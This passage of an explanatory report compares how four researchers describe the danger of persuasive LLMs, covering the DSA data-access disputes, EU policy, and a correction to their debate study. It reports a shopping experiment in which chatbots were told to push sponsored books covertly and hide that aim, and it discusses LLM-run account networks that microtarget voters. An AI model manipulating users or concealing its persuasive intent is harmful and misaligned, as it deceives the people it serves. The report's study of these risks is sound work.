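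The first half of Gallotti's remark fits badly with his other proposals. A counter-narrative is useful only if an LLM can find the weak points in a misleading argument, and the models in the conspiracy experiments did this well. His advice makes more sense as a warning that an LLM will argue for any position its operator chooses.

It is also hard to follow, because an AI can persuade people even when they know it is an AI, and they seldom notice when it makes false claims. A critical reader would have to check the facts and ask what is missing, which few people will do for every post. Some projects try to teach this habit. At the Brussels event in December 2025, one of them, TITAN, presented a chatbot that asks users about the sources and arguments behind a claim instead of giving a verdict.

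Some evidence suggests that a critical attitude helps people accept good corrections. Using data from the 2024 experiment, Costello and colleagues found that the AI's effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase in participants' openness to evidence against their beliefs. They measured this openness about 12 days after the dialogue, so being persuaded may have affected how people described themselves. The AI was also telling the truth, so the finding doesn't show whether the same attitude protects people from an AI that isn't.

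### Access to platform data

AI4TRUST's requests for platform data under the Digital Services Act (DSA) failed. Speaking on Sky TG24 afterwards, Gallotti called for "a clearer and more effective procedure".

According to GDI, AI4TRUST applied to X in March 2024, and X refused a month later on the grounds that the research would not serve solely to understand "systemic risks", the large-scale harms that the DSA covers. Meta refused in December 2024, arguing that a detection tool built on its data would be a "derivative work", which its terms prohibit. The partners did not formally apply to TikTok because informal contacts suggested that it would refuse too.

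The DSA gives researchers two ways to get platform data. They apply to the platform itself for data that anyone can see on it, as the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán explains in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. For other data, such as records of what a platform recommended to its users, they apply to a national regulator for "vetted" status. To qualify, they must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or measures against them, and publish their results free of charge, according to the European Commission (2025).

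Vetted access has started slowly. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. By then, the Commission had also fined X, in its first decision of this kind under the DSA. Of 46 applications registered by a research network, 20 had succeeded, 14 had failed and 12 were undecided, according to an April 2026 tally that GDI cites. The most common reason for rejection was the one X had given AI4TRUST.

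Gallotti's request for a better procedure has been partly met, because a regulator rather than the platform now judges whether a project seeking vetted access concerns systemic risks. The change came too late to help AI4TRUST. GDI wants decisions made within 60 days, because a project with three years of funding cannot spend much of that time waiting.

### The European Democracy Shield and the law

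Gallotti's main statement on government policy concerns the European Democracy Shield, the EU's plan to protect elections, independent media and public debate from manipulation. In Brussels on 2 December 2025, he said that researchers now had to work out how to interpret and build it. He argued that AI4TRUST and the related project AI-CODE had already provided the tools, and saw "a major opportunity to create a new platform informed by AI research", Fondazione Bruno Kessler reports. At the Euractiv conference on 4 February 2026, he said that cooperation between European projects was leading towards shared infrastructure.

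These requests concern using and connecting research tools, with little about what governments should forbid or require. Others at the December event put more emphasis on the law. According to EDMO, Clara Jiménez Cruz of Maldita argued that Europe already has strong rules against online manipulation but enforces them timidly. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, a member of the AI4TRUST consortium, said in February that its tools were "not supposed to supplant European regulation", quoted in FBK's *AI4TRUST in Brussels* (2026).

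GDI has gone further than Gallotti. It wants large platforms to report on foreign interference in their yearly risk assessments, connect their systems to approved outside detection tools, and disclose when their algorithms amplify a post. Gallotti coordinated the project that prompted these proposals, but they are GDI's own.

Gallotti has not specified any legal measure apart from better access to data. He has not said whether the law should require labels on AI-written political messages, restrict the use of personal data for microtargeting, make platforms check who is behind an account, or hold AI companies responsible when campaigns misuse their models. The gap in his proposals is largest for microtargeting, because a tool that monitors public posts cannot detect a message that a campaign shows to only one person.

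## Do Gallotti's co-authors describe the danger in the same way?

Gallotti and his three co-authors on the debate experiment broadly describe the danger in the same way, and all four signed a warning about personalised persuasion in disinformation campaigns. In their separate comments, Salvi and West put more weight on personal data and elections than Gallotti does, while Horta Ribeiro has said little.

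### What all four signed

In the article's closing discussion, Salvi and colleagues warn that someone running a large disinformation campaign could give chatbots "fine-grained digital traces and behavioural data" to help them adapt to each target. They expect data on personality or moral values to work better than the six facts they used, and expect further gains from better prompts and extra training. They mention "malicious propaganda" but don't discuss elections or networks of accounts.

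They propose that platforms "extend their efforts to implement measures countering the spread of AI-driven persuasion", a request already made in the 2024 working paper. They also suggest that LLMs could write personalised counter-narratives for bystanders. Gallotti repeats both proposals almost word for word in FBK's announcement, so the whole group shares them.

The article also helps explain Gallotti's puzzling reference to "early results". Its authors credit the promising results against conspiracy beliefs to an earlier study of dialogues with GPT-4, not to AI4TRUST. But one of their sources for the idea of counter-narratives is a 2024 white paper that AI4TRUST published with several other projects, which may be why Gallotti linked the results to AI4TRUST.

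Neither proposal concerns the law. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School told Science Media Centre Spain that the authors want "platforms and regulators" to act, but their closing appeal addresses only researchers and platforms.

The correction of September 2026 added a caution about crediting GPT-4's advantage to personal data but left most of the warning unchanged. The notice lists no change to the statement that concerns about personalisation "are warranted", or to a later passage about why personalised GPT-4 was "significantly more effective" than GPT-4 without the data. The later passage should have changed too, because the authors no longer claim to have established that difference.

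### Salvi and West on elections

Salvi has described the danger in the most detail. In May 2025 he asked Guardian readers to imagine "armies of bots microtargeting undecided voters" with political stories that feel authentic, as Davis (2025) reports in *AI Can Be More Persuasive Than Humans in Debates, Scientists Find*. He added that such influence would be hard to trace, harder to regulate, and almost impossible to debunk in real time. Gallotti made the same point about debunking to MIT Technology Review that month.

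Salvi went further than Gallotti on whether anyone was already doing this, telling the Guardian he would be surprised if malicious actors hadn't started. In remarks to Nature, reported in Slashdot's *AI is More Persuasive Than People in Online Debates*, he called the finding "both fascinating and terrifying" and said people would obviously use LLMs once they saw how persuasive the models are. These are reasonable guesses about motives, but he did not cite an actual campaign.

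He was more careful in a longer interview that July with the psychology news site PsyPost, published as Dolan (2025), *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"*. He said that people in at least 76 countries had voted in 2024, and that there was so far no evidence that AI had played a significant role in those elections. He also called it an open question whether GPT-4 would do as well in ordinary online arguments.

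The word "superhuman" in the headline is Salvi's own. It was too strong for an experiment whose human debaters were ordinary online workers. The later experiments against champion debaters support it better, at least for text conversations.

Salvi attributed GPT-4's success mainly to its use of personal data. For example, he told PsyPost that in a debate about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, GPT-4 presented the policy to Republicans as a source of economic growth and innovation, and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality. The example shows how an LLM can tailor an argument, but not that the tailored version changes more minds than a good general one.

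West made his best-known remark earlier, about the 2024 working paper, which had 820 participants. He said that connecting Facebook likes to an LLM would be "Cambridge Analytica on steroids", according to EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion*. Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that claimed it could infer people's personality traits from Facebook data and use them to target political messages, according to Tech Policy Press' *Study Suggests We Should Worry About Political Microtargeting Powered by Generative AI*. West argued that the six facts in the experiment were only a small part of what an AI model could learn about someone from social media.

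Before the 2024 US presidential election, West was certain that people would use LLMs "to try to swing the election". This prediction was only about attempts, so it is compatible with Salvi's later observation that AI had no demonstrated role in the results. A campaign can try and fail, or succeed without leaving evidence.

West also had an explanation for why people gained nothing from the same data GPT-4 received. He said that AI models are almost every human on the internet put together, because they have learned from millions of online discussions and books on the psychology of persuasion. If so, they should also have an advantage over people when they have no information about the person they are talking to.

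Salvi has said more than West about the benefits of persuasive AI. He told the Guardian and PsyPost that it could reduce conspiracy beliefs and political polarisation, and could encourage people to exercise or eat less meat. He said people often want to change such habits but lack motivation. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with exercise has chosen to be persuaded, but a bystander who receives one of Gallotti's counter-narratives may not have.

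### Persuasion by a chatbot that people choose to use

Horta Ribeiro seems to have made no public comment on the debate experiment, although his lab's Princeton page lists press coverage of it in more than a dozen outlets. The closest is a general remark in an August 2025 Bluesky post, in which Horta Ribeiro (2025) wrote that whether AI systems truly understand matters less than how they reshape "jobs, politics, and culture".

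He has commented on a later experiment about shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue. They had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first, and others talked to one of five recent LLMs.

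| How participants chose | Share who picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot with neutral descriptions, sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference. Hiding the aim reduced the chatbot's success by a third, but only 14.6% of participants in that group reported noticing any bias. "It's the persuasive intent that drives the effect," Horta Ribeiro wrote in a post that The Register quotes in *Chatbots are great at manipulating people to buy stuff, Princeton boffins find* (2026). On this account, the danger comes from whoever writes the chatbot's instructions.

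The models also described the other books briefly and flatly, or added warnings about them, and this predicted a sponsored choice more strongly than any form of praise for the sponsored books. A shopper who checked every statement about the sponsored book could still miss the bias, much as a fact-checker would miss a misleading selection of accurate crime reports.

The researchers suggest that the same ability to hide persuasion could be used for political microtargeting. Their experiment is weak evidence for that, because choosing a free e-book is a small decision. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) found that a chatbot covertly arguing about economic policy shifted views by only 0.034 standard deviations.

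Salvi told The Register that companies should separate the system that gives advice from the one that pursues sales, and that independent auditors should inspect chatbots' hidden instructions as well as their behaviour. The article also gives the option of explicit limits on the persuasive techniques that shopping chatbots may use.

### The four side by side

The table combines each author's own remarks with the work they have signed since the debate article. West's row refers to 2024, and Horta Ribeiro's to the shopping experiment.

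| | Who persuades | Main source of danger | Elections | Is misuse happening? | Remedy stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallotti | Networks of LLM-run accounts | Coordination; sometimes microtargeting | Speaks of "public opinion" | Technically possible | Platform safeguards, detection, counter-narratives |
| Salvi | "Armies of bots"; later, shopping chatbots | Personal data and scale; later, hidden aims | Undecided voters | Probably | Audits; separating advice from sales |
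| West | Chatbots that readers may take for people | Personal data | The 2024 US election | Certain that people would try | None mentioned |
| Horta Ribeiro | Shopping chatbots | The instruction to persuade | Not mentioned | Companies are testing adverts in chatbots | Audits; separating advice from sales |

The differences are smaller than they look. Gallotti's network and Salvi's armies of bots are nearly the same idea, and both men say nobody could debunk the results in time. Salvi gave longer interviews than Gallotti, so he had more room to mention voters and benefits. West was speaking in an election year. None of them has publicly disputed what another said, and if a topic is missing from a few printed sentences, the journalist may simply not have asked about it or may have left it out.

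The difference between the remedies is more useful, because each applies to a different persuader and addressing both dangers would require both. An auditor can inspect a shopping chatbot if the law or the company allows it, but a covert operator running a freely available model would never submit the model's instructions for inspection. Tools like AI4TRUST's can search public posts for that operator's accounts, but they can't access a private conversation between a shopper and a chatbot.

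### Which warnings does the correction weaken?

West's comparison with Cambridge Analytica depends most on personalisation. It assumes that an LLM persuades better when it knows more about its target, and the debate experiment no longer establishes this even for six basic facts. In the joint article, the authors reasoned that if so little information helped so much, detailed profiles would probably help more. Detailed profiles may still help, but it is now uncertain whether the six facts did.

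Salvi's 2025 explanation that GPT-4 won by knowing "how to push your buttons" is now weaker, because it relied on the comparison that the authors have withdrawn. But the armies of bots he described would be a threat even if they sent every undecided voter the same arguments.

On these estimates, West and Salvi could still be right. In the earlier example, a participant's chance of ending above a given point on the rating scale rose from 25% after debating a human to about 38% after debating personalised GPT-4. It would be about 29% after debating GPT-4 without personal data, so most of the 13-point increase would come from the data. But neither step, from 25% to 29% or from 29% to 38%, is statistically significant by itself.

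Gallotti's warning about networks depends less on personalisation. An operator with thousands of accounts gains from their number and low cost even if each one argues only about as well as a person. But GPT-4 without personal data did not clearly beat people in the debate experiment, so the warning about networks that use no personal data depends on the later studies.

The experiment did not test coordinated accounts, so the correction does not weaken that part of the warning. But it weakens Gallotti's case as much as Salvi's when Gallotti relies on personal data, as he does in his remarks on microtargeting and the abstract of his 2025 talk in Trento.
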